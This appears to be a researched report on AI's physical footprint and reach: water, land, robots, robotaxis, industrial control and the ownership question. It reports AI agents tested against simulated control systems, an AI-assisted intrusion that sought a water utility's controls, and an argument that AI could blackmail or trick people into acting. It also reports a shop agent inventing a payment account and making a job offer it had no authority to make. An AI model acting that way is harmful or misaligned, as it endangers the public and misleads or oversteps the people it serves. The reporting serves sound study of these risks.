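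Forecasts of the end of the shortage range from 2028 to 2030 or later. IDC expects relief in the second half of 2028. SK Hynix, the world's second-largest memory maker, says demand will exceed supply through 2030, and has signed long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity (Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). TechRadar's *RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030' warns SK Hynix* (2026) points out that chipmakers benefit when investors expect high prices to last. Their forecasts therefore deserve some suspicion, but independent forecasters have been too optimistic so far. In December 2025, IDC's pessimistic scenario had phone shipments falling 5.2% in 2026, and in February it expected memory supply to stabilize by mid-2027.

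The shortage could end sooner if AI companies cut their spending. SK Hynix's shares lost half their value between mid-2026 and late October because investors feared this. Memory makers also have a long history of building too much. Slower price growth alone would not help buyers much. TrendForce's quarterly forecasts, reported in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), imply that ordinary DRAM will cost 8% to 31% more at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026.

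### How much water data centers use

Hydrologists distinguish between withdrawing water and consuming it. Withdrawn water is consumed if it evaporates or otherwise doesn't return to the local supply. A power plant that pumps river water past its pipes and returns it slightly warmer withdraws a lot but consumes little.

Data centers consume water on site when they cool by evaporation. Evaporating a liter of water removes about 0.68 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a data center that removed all its heat this way would evaporate about 1.5 liters for each kilowatt-hour of electricity it used. Most use less water because they rely on outside air or on chillers, which work like large refrigerators. Chillers can save nearly all the water but need more electricity, and the power plants that supply it may consume water too.

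The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi et al., Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory) estimated that US data centers consumed about 17.4 billion gallons of water on site in 2023, and that generating their electricity consumed another 211 billion gallons. The table compares these amounts with national figures for 2015 from the US Geological Survey's *Estimated Use of Water in the United States in 2015* (Dieter et al., 2018).

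| Use in the United States | Water consumed per day |
|---|---|
| Irrigation (2015) | 73 billion gallons |
| Power plants with steam turbines (2015) | 4.3 billion gallons |
| Electricity for data centers (2023) | 0.58 billion gallons |
| Cooling at data centers (2023) | 0.05 billion gallons |

Irrigation therefore consumed about 1,500 times as much water as data centers did on site. Factories and other industrial sites with their own water supplies withdrew 14.8 billion gallons a day in 2015, though the survey includes no estimate of how much of that they consumed. AI accounts for only part of the data centers' water and electricity use.

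Data centers used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, and 4.4% of the power plants' 4.3 billion gallons is 0.19 billion. The laboratory's figure of 0.58 billion gallons for electricity is higher mainly because it includes evaporation from reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams. Much of that water would evaporate without data centers, since the reservoirs also store water for farms and cities. The lower figure is therefore probably the better guide to how much data centers compete with people for water.

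On-site water use is growing, however. Shehabi and colleagues projected that the largest data centers, run by companies such as Google and Amazon, would consume between 16 and 33 billion gallons of water on site in 2028.

### Water per question

The best-known claim about AI and water is that a chatbot conversation uses a bottle of it. The original estimate comes from *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which calculated that GPT-3, a model from 2020, used half a liter for every 10 to 50 medium-length answers. That is 10 to 50 milliliters per answer, including water consumed at power plants.

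Newer measurements are much lower. Google's engineers reported in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) that the median text question to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 milliliters of water, about five drops. The water figure excludes water consumed at power plants. Adding that at the Berkeley laboratory's average of 4.5 liters per kilowatt-hour brings the total to about 1.3 milliliters, between a seventh and a fortieth of the older estimate.

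Google measured its own product, and a median doesn't show how much water the longest and most demanding requests use. An AI agent that works for an hour may run its model hundreds of times. In 2025 Mistral, a French AI company, counted more of the supply chain and estimated 45 milliliters of water for a page of text. Even at that rate, a person's questions would be a tiny part of their daily water use. The average American used 82 gallons (about 310 liters) a day at home in 2015, as much as roughly 7,000 of Mistral's pages.

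### Water in two towns

The Dalles is a city of about 16,000 people in the dry country east of Oregon's Cascade mountains, with some 14 inches of rain a year. Google has had data centers there since 2006. In 2021 they used 355 million gallons of water, or 29% of the city's total, and their use had nearly tripled in five years. People know this only because The Oregonian, a Portland newspaper, asked for the records. The city sued to withhold them, arguing that they were a trade secret, and gave up after 13 months.

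Nobody has shown that households in The Dalles went without water because of Google. In 2021 the company agreed to spend $28.5 million on the city's water system and to give the city groundwater rights that had belonged to an aluminum smelter on Google's land. If the new supply covers the data centers' use, Google is not competing with residents for water, even though it uses a large share. Whether the supply is enough will depend on dry years, when the mountain streams that feed the city run low.

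A more direct complaint comes from Newton County, Georgia, which has a much wetter climate. The New York Times reported in 2025 that a couple's well had begun to fail after Meta started building a data center about 1,000 feet from their home. Meta commissioned a groundwater study, which found it unlikely that the data center was responsible. No independent measurements from before construction seem to exist, so it is hard to tell who is right. The newspaper also reported that the site used about 10% of the county's water and that water rates were due to rise by 33% over two years. Other data centers and new housing were also adding to demand, so only part of that increase can be due to Meta.

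### Land near data centers

Data centers use very little of a country's land. In 2025 Hines, a property investment company, estimated that new ones would need about 40,000 acres worldwide over five years. The United States alone has about 880 million acres of farmland. But developers want large, flat sites near high-voltage lines and fiber-optic cables, and they can outbid almost anyone for them.

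The clearest evidence of competition for land comes from Northern Virginia. In 2025 Amazon paid $700 million for about 190 acres in Bristow, about $3.6 million an acre, which is more than 800 times the average price of US farmland. The seller, the homebuilder Stanley Martin, had earlier planned about 500 homes on the site. This comes close to a documented case of a data center displacing housing, although Stanley Martin may have used the money to build elsewhere. Land for homes near Washington is also scarce, and data center developers are bidding for it too.

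Bristow is in Prince William County, where officials rezoned about 2,100 acres of mostly rural land in 2023 for a complex called the Digital Gateway. Many of the landowners had asked for the change so they could sell at a far higher price. They were hardly victims of competition, but their neighbors had to accept the buildings without a share of the money. Tenant farmers, who work about 39% of US farmland, are in a similar position because they lose their fields when the owner sells. In August 2025 a judge threw out the Digital Gateway rezoning because the county had not given the public proper notice.

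Residents can also gain from data centers. In Loudoun County, also in northern Virginia, data centers provide well over a third of the county government's general revenue, which has helped keep taxes on homes low. Even so, in March 2025 the county ended a rule that let developers build data centers in some areas without a public hearing.

Other places temporarily stopped all approvals. In August 2025 St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium after residents objected to a project near the city's drinking-water wells. DeKalb County, Georgia, extended its moratorium into 2026, and New Orleans and Madison, Wisconsin, adopted theirs in January 2026. The next month, New York legislators introduced a bill to halt new permits statewide for at least three years. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, counted $98 billion of US projects that opponents helped block or delay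 in the second quarter of 2025.

Local governments can refuse a data center, but a refusal may only change the design. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the 290-acre site of Project Blue, a data center that would have used city water. The developer went ahead outside the city limits with a plan for air cooling, which avoids most of the water use but uses more electricity.

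### A one-gigawatt site beside a town

The largest AI data centers now need about a gigawatt of power. The OpenAI campus in Abilene, Texas, for example, has a planned capacity of 1.2 gigawatts on roughly 1,000 acres. Suppose a 1,000-acre site draws one gigawatt all year, next to a town of 30,000 people in 12,000 households. Each household uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a month, each person uses 82 gallons of water a day at home, and the town has 3,000 people per square mile.

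| | One-gigawatt site | Town's homes |
|---|---|---|
| Average power | 1,000 megawatts | 16 megawatts |
| Water per day | 2.4 million gallons | 2.5 million gallons |
| Land | 1,000 acres | 6,400 acres, including streets and shops |

The site uses as much electricity as 730,000 households, about 61 times as many as the town has. If it consumes water at the 2023 US average for data centers, about 0.38 liters per kilowatt-hour, it uses as much water as the town's homes. With chillers and a closed loop of cooling water, it could use almost none. If it relied entirely on evaporation for cooling, it would need about 9.5 million gallons a day, nearly four times as much as the homes. Most of the water people use indoors returns to a river after treatment, while evaporated water leaves the area.

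Generating the electricity takes more water or land, possibly far from the site. An efficient gas plant with cooling towers consumes about 0.2 gallons per kilowatt-hour, which adds 4.8 million gallons a day. Solar panels need hardly any water, but on average they produce only about a quarter of their full output. The site would therefore need 4 gigawatts of them, plus batteries for the night. At six acres per megawatt, the panels would cover 24,000 acres, nearly four times the area of the town.

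### Why a small national share can still be scarce locally

The water that US data centers consumed on site in 2023 averages about 15,000 gallons a day for each of the country's 3,100 or so counties, as much as 190 people use at home. If the consumption had been spread that evenly, no water utility would have noticed it. The one-gigawatt site alone would consume 5% of the national total, all from one local system.

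A local water system can't easily draw on the national surplus. A million gallons of water weighs about 3,800 metric tons, so a town can rarely afford to bring it far, and in the western United States it also needs a legal right to the water. Timing makes shortages worse because evaporative cooling uses the most water on the hottest afternoons, when farmers are irrigating and people are watering their gardens. A utility with plenty of water over the year may still run short in August, and its pipes and treatment works have to be large enough to meet demand on the hottest days.

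Farming uses much more water than data centers do, but a city can't always use the water that farms save. If a city and a data center depend on the same wells, water saved by a farmer 500 miles away doesn't help because it stays in a different aquifer. A nearby farmer could sell some water to the city if state law allows it and a canal or pipeline connects them. Otherwise the city has to find a new source, limit the data center's use or ask residents to use less.

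## How does AI act on the physical world today?

Digital confinement is a claim about both what AI systems do and what they need. AI systems already have some of the physical capability that Milton Mueller thinks an AI beyond human control would need. They steer cars, move robot arms, adjust cooling plants and occasionally get people to do things. Driverless taxis carry hundreds of thousands of passengers a week, but a website where AI agents can hire people for errands seems to have produced very little work.

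### From a model's output to movement

A robot model outputs numbers that stand for movements, much as a chatbot outputs numbers that stand for pieces of words. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, was a language model adapted to control robots. It took in a camera image and an instruction such as "pick up the apple", and output eight whole numbers. One signaled whether to continue or stop, three gave the change in the hand's position, three gave the change in its angle, and one opened or closed the gripper. Each movement number ran from 0 to 255. If the hand could move up to 5 centimeters left or right in one step, 0 would mean 5 centimeters left, 255 would mean 5 centimeters right, and each step up in number would be about 0.4 millimeters further right.

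The largest version of RT-2 could do this only one to three times a second, which is too slow to catch a slipping cup. Many newer robots therefore use a large, slow model to plan and a small, fast one to control movement. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, described one such system, Helix, in 2025. Seven to nine times a second, a model with 7 billion weights processes the camera images and the instruction, and outputs a list of numbers that represents what the robot should do. A much smaller network, with 80 million weights, combines the latest list with new images and the positions of the joints, and sets a target for each joint 200 times a second.

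A motor controller then turns each target into force. A common formula is:

τ = K₁ × (target angle − actual angle) − K₂ × speed

Here τ is the motor's torque, or turning force, and K₁ and K₂ are constants that engineers choose. Suppose an elbow is at rest 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) short of its target, and K₁ is 50 newton-meters per radian. The motor applies 5 newton-meters, about enough to hold up a half-kilogram weight at the end of a one-meter rod. The torque shrinks as the elbow nears its target, and the second term acts as a brake. This last step is ordinary engineering and needs no AI.

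Most robot models have no sense of touch. Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can't Do Science* (2026) lists seven major models released through 2024 and notes that none used touch sensors. However, Helix 02, which Figure released in January 2026, takes readings from the robot's fingertips, and Figure has shown it picking up single pills and unloading a dishwasher.

A driverless car also turns sensor readings into movement, and its readings usually come from radar and laser sensors as well as cameras. Its software identifies other road users, predicts where they will go and chooses a path, and controllers convert the path into steering, acceleration and braking. Driving is in some ways easier than unloading a dishwasher, because the car has to avoid objects rather than handle them.

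### How well robots handle unfamiliar tasks

Companies usually show robots doing practiced tasks in familiar rooms. Google DeepMind reported that its RT-2 model succeeded in 62% of trials with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, compared with 32% for the previous model. In 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested π0, a general-purpose robot model from Physical Intelligence, in their own laboratory. Over more than 300 trials, the robot got about 42% of the way through its tasks on average. Because that average includes partial progress, the robot finished no more than about 42% of the tasks.

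Physical Intelligence has released better models since then. Benjie Holson, a roboticist, designed a set of household tasks he thought existing methods could not do, including spreading peanut butter, turning a sock inside out and using a key. He expected some to take a year or more. According to Nautilus, the company claimed to have done all of them within three months, in late 2025, using standard cameras and simple pincer grippers. This surprised Holson and was a real advance, but the company had trained its model on demonstrations of each task. The result shows how quickly a robot can learn a new job from examples, but is little evidence of how well it would do a job without them. Roboticists still disagree about whether cameras can make up for the missing sense of touch.

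### How many robots there are

Factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2018, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). They installed just over 600,000 robots in 2025, 59% of them in China, and the federation forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029.

These figures are poor evidence of what AI can do. The federation uses an international standard that defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator" (International Federation of Robotics, *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application*, 2026). An arm that repeats the same weld all day meets this definition without any AI, and most factory robots still follow fixed programs. The 5 million total does show how much machinery AI could control if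 the owners replaced the software, although a welding arm bolted to the floor would still have limited uses.

| Machines | Latest count | How they are usually directed |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | 5 million in operation (2025) | Fixed programs |
| Amazon's warehouse robots | Over 1 million in operation (mid-2025) | Route-planning software, including AI |
| Full-size humanoid robots | About 7,000 sold (2025) | AI models, often with a human operator |
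| Waymo's driverless taxis | 4,488 in the fleet (November 2026) | AI, with remote advice |
| Pony.ai's driverless taxis | 2,768 in the fleet (September 2026) | AI, with remote monitoring |

Most of Amazon's robots carry shelves or packages across warehouse floors. In July 2025, the company announced its millionth robot and introduced an AI model that coordinates the robots' routes. Amazon estimates that the model cuts their travel time by 10%. Other companies are adding warehouse robots too. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) counts 117,500 transport and logistics robots sold in 2025, up 21%. The count covers only a sample of 238 suppliers of service robots, so the true total is higher.

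Humanoid robots are still rare despite the attention they get. About 7,000 were sold worldwide in 2025, while factories installed about 86 times as many industrial robots. Many of the humanoids were not doing productive work, because research institutions and companies had bought them to collect training data for AI models (The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026)). Carmakers, among the first customers, were testing at most a few dozen per plant. The count includes some robots without legs, since the federation requires only a human-like appearance and the ability to work autonomously in places designed for people. Bank of America's researchers expect shipments of 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030. The 2026 forecast implies a roughly thirteenfold rise in one year, so that year's shipments will be an early test of how reliable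 such forecasts are.

### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are the best example of AI doing a physical job for the public. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, said it reached 500,000 paid rides a week in March 2026 (eWeek's *Waymo Wins Approval for Wider Robotaxi Service Across California* (2026)). Apollo Go, run by the Chinese company Baidu, provided about 350,000 rides a week early in the year and had passed 22 million in total by April (City News Service's *China's Robotaxi 'Profit Milestone' Depends on How You Calculate It* (2026)).

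Robotaxi fleets are small but growing fast. Waymo had 3,791 vehicles at the time of a safety recall in May (Fox Business, *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*, 2026) and 4,488 in November, when two more recalls covered its whole fleet (AutoSpies, *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, 2026). Pony.ai, a Chinese company, planned to grow from 2,768 vehicles at the end of September to 3,500 by the end of the year (am730, *小馬智行第三季業績 股東應佔虧損按年跌14%*). Together, the two companies now have more cars than the roughly 7,000 Goldman Sachs counted in the world's commercial fleet in 2025. The bank expects a million by 2030 (cited in Global Times, *Chinese companies make new progress in driverless taxi development*, 2026).

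The cars operate only in places and conditions that their companies have approved, and they still make mistakes that few human drivers would. The May recall followed an incident in which an empty Waymo car slowed down for a flooded road but did not stop. In another incident, a police officer directing traffic signaled a car to stop. Passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer, and it rolled forward into a collision. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways because its cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, and the company then stopped using freeways throughout the United States (The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026)). Waymo says its cars cause far fewer injuries than human drivers would. This can be true despite these mistakes, because the cars may avoid many of the ordinary crashes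 that happen when drivers are drunk or looking at a phone.

Driverless taxis also take up road space, which leaves less for other people in a crowded city. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used the company's filings with the state to show that its cars drove 33.3 million miles in California from July to September 2026, about 16 million of them (47.9%) without a passenger. Taxis with human drivers also cruise around empty, so only part of this is extra traffic. But Waymo's cars drove 18% more miles than in the previous quarter while giving 3% fewer rides. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand or that Waymo was preparing to enter new areas.

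### How often the cars need human help

When a driverless car cannot work out what to do, it can ask a person in a remote office for help. For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven American companies in early 2026 how often this happens, and all seven refused to answer. California filings give a partial answer for Waymo. According to Hubbard, its staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times in the third quarter, which is about four times per hundred rides, or once every 206 miles.

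Answering these requests takes very little labor. If each took two minutes, the quarter's requests would add up to about 5,400 hours, enough to keep two or three people busy at any given moment for all of California. Early in the year, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to Futurism. It presumably needs the extra people because requests come in bursts.

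Requests for human help surged on December 20, 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo told the state regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area that day. The cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to cross. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. An average of four requests per hundred rides therefore understates how much the service relies on people, because the cars need the most help when conditions are worst for everyone.

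At most driverless-vehicle companies, remote staff can only advise the vehicle's software. Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that its specialists cannot drive a truck remotely and that the software acts on a suggestion only when it finds a safe way to do so. Tesla's remote staff, however, can drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour. Signal delay is a good reason to let the car drive itself. Half of Waymo's remote assistants are in the Philippines, and a signal takes about 250 milliseconds to travel one way between them and a car. In that time, a car going 25 miles per hour moves nearly 3 meters.

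The companies also say that their software would ignore dangerous advice. But federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant, who was supposed to be the safeguard.

Humanoid robots depend more heavily on people. The International Federation of Robotics says that most of their current uses are specialized and often require teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. No figures like California's exist for humanoids, so a video of one folding laundry is weak evidence of autonomy unless the company says who or what was controlling it.

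### Military drones and automated laboratories

Drones in the war in Ukraine use AI mainly for the last part of a flight, when jamming often cuts the link to the pilot. On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked Russian bomber bases with 117 drones that trucks had carried deep into Russia. People piloted the drones, but the service said that AI software took over and completed the mission when some of them lost their signal. No outside source has confirmed how many drones switched to AI control. The attack did real damage, but people had chosen the targets and planned the routes, so the software operated within narrow limits.

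In laboratories, AI models can choose experiments for robots to carry out. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, reported in February 2026 that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 mixtures for making proteins outside living cells. Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested them, the model used the results to choose the next batch, and the cost of making a protein fell by 40%. People still had to prepare and load the chemicals. Such experiments suit machines because they consist of moving small amounts of liquid between identical trays. Nautilus cites an estimate of 8,000 to 10,000 kinds of scientific instrument in use, of which only a few hundred have automated versions. An automated centrifuge can cost $80,000, compared with $2,000 for one that a person operates.

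### Software that runs pumps, grids and cooling plants

An AI system can move something without a robot if a computer already controls it. Industrial control systems, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, power lines and factory machines, have existed for decades. In a simple case, a sensor measures the water level in a town's tank. A small computer beside the tank might start a pump when the level falls below 3.5 meters and stop it when the level reaches a target of 4 meters. Operators in a control room can see the level and change the target.

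In such a system, AI might forecast tomorrow's demand for water and leave the operator to act on the forecast, change the target while the computer beside the tank works as before, or control the pump directly. The risk depends a great deal on which of these the owner allows and whether the older equipment can overrule the AI. If a separate float switch cuts the power at 4.5 meters, a bad decision by the AI can waste electricity but cannot flood the street.

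Google gave AI control of the cooling in several of its data centers in 2018, after two years of using it only to make recommendations to the operators. Every five minutes, the system collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and the system picks the one that should use the least energy while staying within safety limits. The data center's own control system checks the instructions before carrying them out, and the operators can take back control at any time. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%.

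This kind of control can free up resources for people. Suppose cooling takes a tenth of the electricity at the one-gigawatt site from the earlier example. Saving 30% of that would free up 30 megawatts, nearly twice as much as all the homes in the neighboring town use. But the owner might use that power to run more chips.

Heavy industry has moved more cautiously. In 2022, AI software from the Japanese company Yokogawa ran a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days, adjusting valves that experienced workers had previously set by hand. The plant's owner, ENEOS Materials, adopted it permanently the following year. On power grids, operators use AI mainly to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms, but software runs some batteries automatically. Tesla's Autobidder, for example, determines when a large battery in South Australia buys and sells power.

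Unlike chatbots, most of these systems are narrow programs that engineers built for one job, and users cannot talk them into doing another. Government agencies are much warier of language models. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its counterparts in several other countries, including Australia and Britain, published guidance on AI in industrial control systems. They advised operators to keep people responsible for safety, to retain the ability to return to manual control, and to send data out to AI systems without opening a route back into the control system. They also said that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions. The guidance is voluntary, and no public register shows how many operators follow it.

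### Attacks on industrial control systems

People can also take control of physical equipment without the owner's permission. In December 2015, hackers broke into three Ukrainian electricity companies and remotely switched off substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. The hackers did not use AI, but the attack is relevant to digital confinement because it shows that someone can cut a city's power using only a network connection.

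The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has studied whether AI agents could do something similar. It built a simulated industrial control system and divided an attack on it into seven steps. In results published in March 2026, the best models completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no attempt got beyond the third. The same models did considerably better against a simulated office network. The simulation had no defenders, which made the test easier than a real attack. But models have become much better at hacking since then, so the scores are probably out of date.

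Dragos, an industrial security company, reported in 2026 that an intruder had used commercial AI models in a break-in at the water utility of Monterrey, Mexico. The AI recognized that the utility's network might lead to its control equipment and tried to get in, but failed. A person had chosen to attack the utility, but the AI identified a more dangerous target that the person may not have had in mind. There is no publicly confirmed case of an AI-assisted attack changing how a real pump or power line operated. However, victims often keep such incidents quiet, and investigators may be unable to tell whether an attacker used AI.

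### People who act at an AI's request

AI systems can also act on the physical world through people. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* (If Anyone Builds It) argues that an AI could pay, blackmail or trick people into helping it, or just ask, and compares this to crime bosses running their empires from prison. Its early examples are a storytelling event that AI agents organized and a Halloween parade that did not exist.

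AI Digest, a group that gives AI agents long tasks and publishes what they do, told four agents to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. The agents had computers, email and a social media account. After they had worked for 26 days, 23 people came to Dolores Park in San Francisco on June 18, 2025, to hear the story and vote on how it should continue. According to AI Digest, the agents wasted a lot of time, partly because one of them had invented a list of 93 contacts. They also needed a human volunteer to run the event. Many of the guests probably came because an invitation from an AI was unusual, and later events would not have that advantage.

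The Dublin Halloween parade is a much weaker example. On October 31, 2024, a large crowd gathered on O'Connell Street for a parade that a website had advertised, and the police told them that there wasn't one. If Anyone Builds It attributes this to a language model that drew the crowd "without even trying". The website's owner, Nazir Ali, told reporters that his staff had made a mistake and that they used AI only to help with the writing. He had an interest in saying so, but nobody has shown that an AI invented the parade. A web page that ranks high enough in a search engine can draw a crowd whether a person or an AI wrote it.

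AI agents can get people's help more dependably by paying them than by relying on novelty or error. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents post errands and pay people to do them. It soon claimed hundreds of thousands of registered workers. Reece Rogers, a reporter for Wired magazine, signed up and earned nothing in two days. Most of the jobs he found were publicity for AI companies, such as delivering flowers with a marketing message attached. This suggests that many people are willing to run errands for an AI, but hardly any AI agents have both errands they need done and money to pay for them.

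Companies whose AI systems need physical help tend to arrange it themselves. Waymo's cars cannot drive off if a passenger leaves a door open, so in early 2026 the company tried paying DoorDash couriers in Atlanta to close it. An AI agent that runs a shop, as a few have in experiments, also needs someone to stock the shelves. Delivery and ride-hailing apps have for years used software to tell millions of drivers where to go next, which is surely the largest case of people moving about on a computer's instructions. The software has no purposes of its own. Its instructions serve the company's purposes, and drivers follow them because the app controls their pay.

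### How persuasive AI systems are

An AI without money would have to persuade people instead. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, compared AI systems with human professionals. The AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

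The donation result is more important here because donors gave something up, whereas people in most persuasion experiments only report whether they have changed their minds, and that change may wear off by the next day. An AI system can also hold thousands of conversations at once, so it could raise far more in total than a canvasser even if it were no more persuasive. But giving money to a good cause is a small and respectable act, so the result doesn't show that AI would be three times as good as a person at getting someone to drive a parcel across town, let alone do something dangerous or illegal. People grow more suspicious as requests become stranger, and crime bosses in prison could rely on loyalty and fear that they had built up over years outside.

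Some users do become attached to an AI, though. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in 2025, so many people demanded it back that the company restored it for paying customers. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that the model had flattered its users without trying to win supporters. Those supporters mostly wrote complaints online, which is far from physical work, but the complaints kept the model running on real machines for longer.

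### How much AI use stays on the screen

For all these examples, the great majority of AI use ends as text, code or pictures. The best public data on chatbots come from *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, which used software to classify about 1.1 million conversations without anyone reading them. Some categories are likely to lead to physical action by the user:

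| Subject of the message | Share of ChatGPT messages |
|---|---|
| How-to advice | 8.5% |
| Health, fitness, beauty and self-care | 5.7% |
| Products to buy | 2.1% |
| Cooking and recipes | 0.9% |
| Total | 17.2% |

By this rough measure, about one in six ChatGPT messages concerns something the user might do away from the screen. The count includes recipes that users never cook and how-to questions about spreadsheets, but it leaves out other requests that may have physical results, such as a student's chemistry question or a letter to a landlord. Still, these errors would have to be very large for physical action to be the main use of ChatGPT.

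Anthropic's models seem to do even more of their work on screens. The company's Economic Index matches conversations with the tasks of different occupations. In data from November 2025, computing and mathematical tasks made up about a third of conversations in Anthropic's chat app and nearly half of the traffic from other companies' software. Farming, fishing and forestry accounted for 0.1% of conversations in the first edition of the index, in early 2025, although farming alone employs about a quarter of the world's workers.

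Direct physical action by AI is rarer still. ChatGPT's users sent about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. Waymo and Apollo Go together provided about 850,000 rides a week in early 2026, or one for every 21,000 messages. This ratio understates how much physical work AI does, because the car's software makes many decisions every second of a ride. Code also blurs the boundary between on-screen and physical work. If an engineer asks a chatbot to write a program for a pump controller, both studies would count that as on-screen work, and neither tracks whether the program is later used to run a pump.

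## Is it AI systems that compete with people, or their owners?

Companies own the data centers that raise household electricity costs, and they sign the contracts for memory chips. Someone who accepts every figure on AI's consumption can therefore still object that AI competes with nobody. On this view, families are competing with Meta or Microsoft, and AI is the companies' equipment, as a trawler is equipment in a dispute between two fishing villages.

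Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, hold a general version of this view. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes AI as a tool that people can and should control, and criticizes the habit of treating it like a separate species. The investor Elad Gil made a similar distinction in 2023 between AI as a technology that people might misuse and AI as a digital life form that might compete with humans.

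In *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*, Yang and Zhai (2025) expect most AI agents to be assets of an owner who controls when they start, what energy they get, who maintains them and when they shut down. Such agents can still work against people. If two applicants for the same job use AI to polish their résumés, one of them will lose, but the applicants are competing with each other. An agent designed to survive would hold resources of its own and could compete with people directly. Yang and Zhai think such designs will remain uncommon because they are risky and have little economic use.

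The objection is right that the owners of AI systems are the ones competing with people today. A household pays the same higher price whoever owns the computers, but ownership affects the remedy. People can tax, sue or vote against the owners, and this works as long as the owners control the machines.

### Who commits the resources

Meta's largest data center, in Richland Parish, a farming area of Louisiana, needed the agreement of many different people.

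| Who decided | What they committed |
|---|---|
| Louisiana's legislature | A sales tax break for data centers (2024) |
| Meta | A $10 billion plan for the site (December 2024) |
| Entergy, the local utility | Three gas plants, about 2.3 gigawatts in all, and a 15-year supply contract |
| Louisiana's elected utility regulators | Approval of the plants, by 4 votes to 1 (August 2025) |
| Funds run by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm | 80% of a $27 billion joint venture that owns the buildings (October 2025) |

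Customers also have a little influence. Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, so most people who ask its AI questions don't pay for the electricity.

People, or organizations run by people, made all of these decisions. Some of them presumably used AI to draft documents or forecast demand, and a forecast can influence a vote, but no AI system could have signed the contracts. Each party decided only its own part, and none had the job of deciding how much gas, land and money AI should have. The regulators ruled on three power plants, and Blue Owl's managers judged whether Meta would pay its rent.

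### A shopkeeper in an office

The ownership objection is weaker when AI systems spend money themselves, as a few have begun to do. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put a version of Anthropic's model Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude lost money at first and did better after some changes.

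The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Anthropic told Claudius that it owned the business and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers by text message. It could not do physical work, so it had to email Andon Labs, whose staff stocked the shop. Andon Labs also acted as the wholesaler, without telling Claudius.

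Claudius was bad at the job. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to customers who pressed for them and, for a while, told people to send payments to an account it had made up. It also said it would deliver goods in person. Anthropic concluded it would not hire Claudius, but thought better tools and instructions could fix many of the failures.

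In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, showed Claudius what each item had cost, and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The shop then rarely had a losing week, and it expanded to New York and London. Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and Anthropic suspected that the business made money despite Cash.

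People still had to step in. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered a member of staff a security job at $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage, and it had no authority to make the offer. Although Claudius was nominally the owner, it had less control over money than most shop assistants have. It could not pay suppliers, because Anthropic had withheld any means of payment so that Claudius would have to check with a person before each purchase.

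Some nights, the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. This may be the experiment's clearest case of AI systems using up a rival resource for nobody's benefit, though the amount was tiny. If each message used as much electricity as Google reported for its median text question, a thousand messages would use about a quarter of a kilowatt-hour, worth a few cents. Long conversations use more. Anthropic eventually stopped the rambling with firmer instructions.

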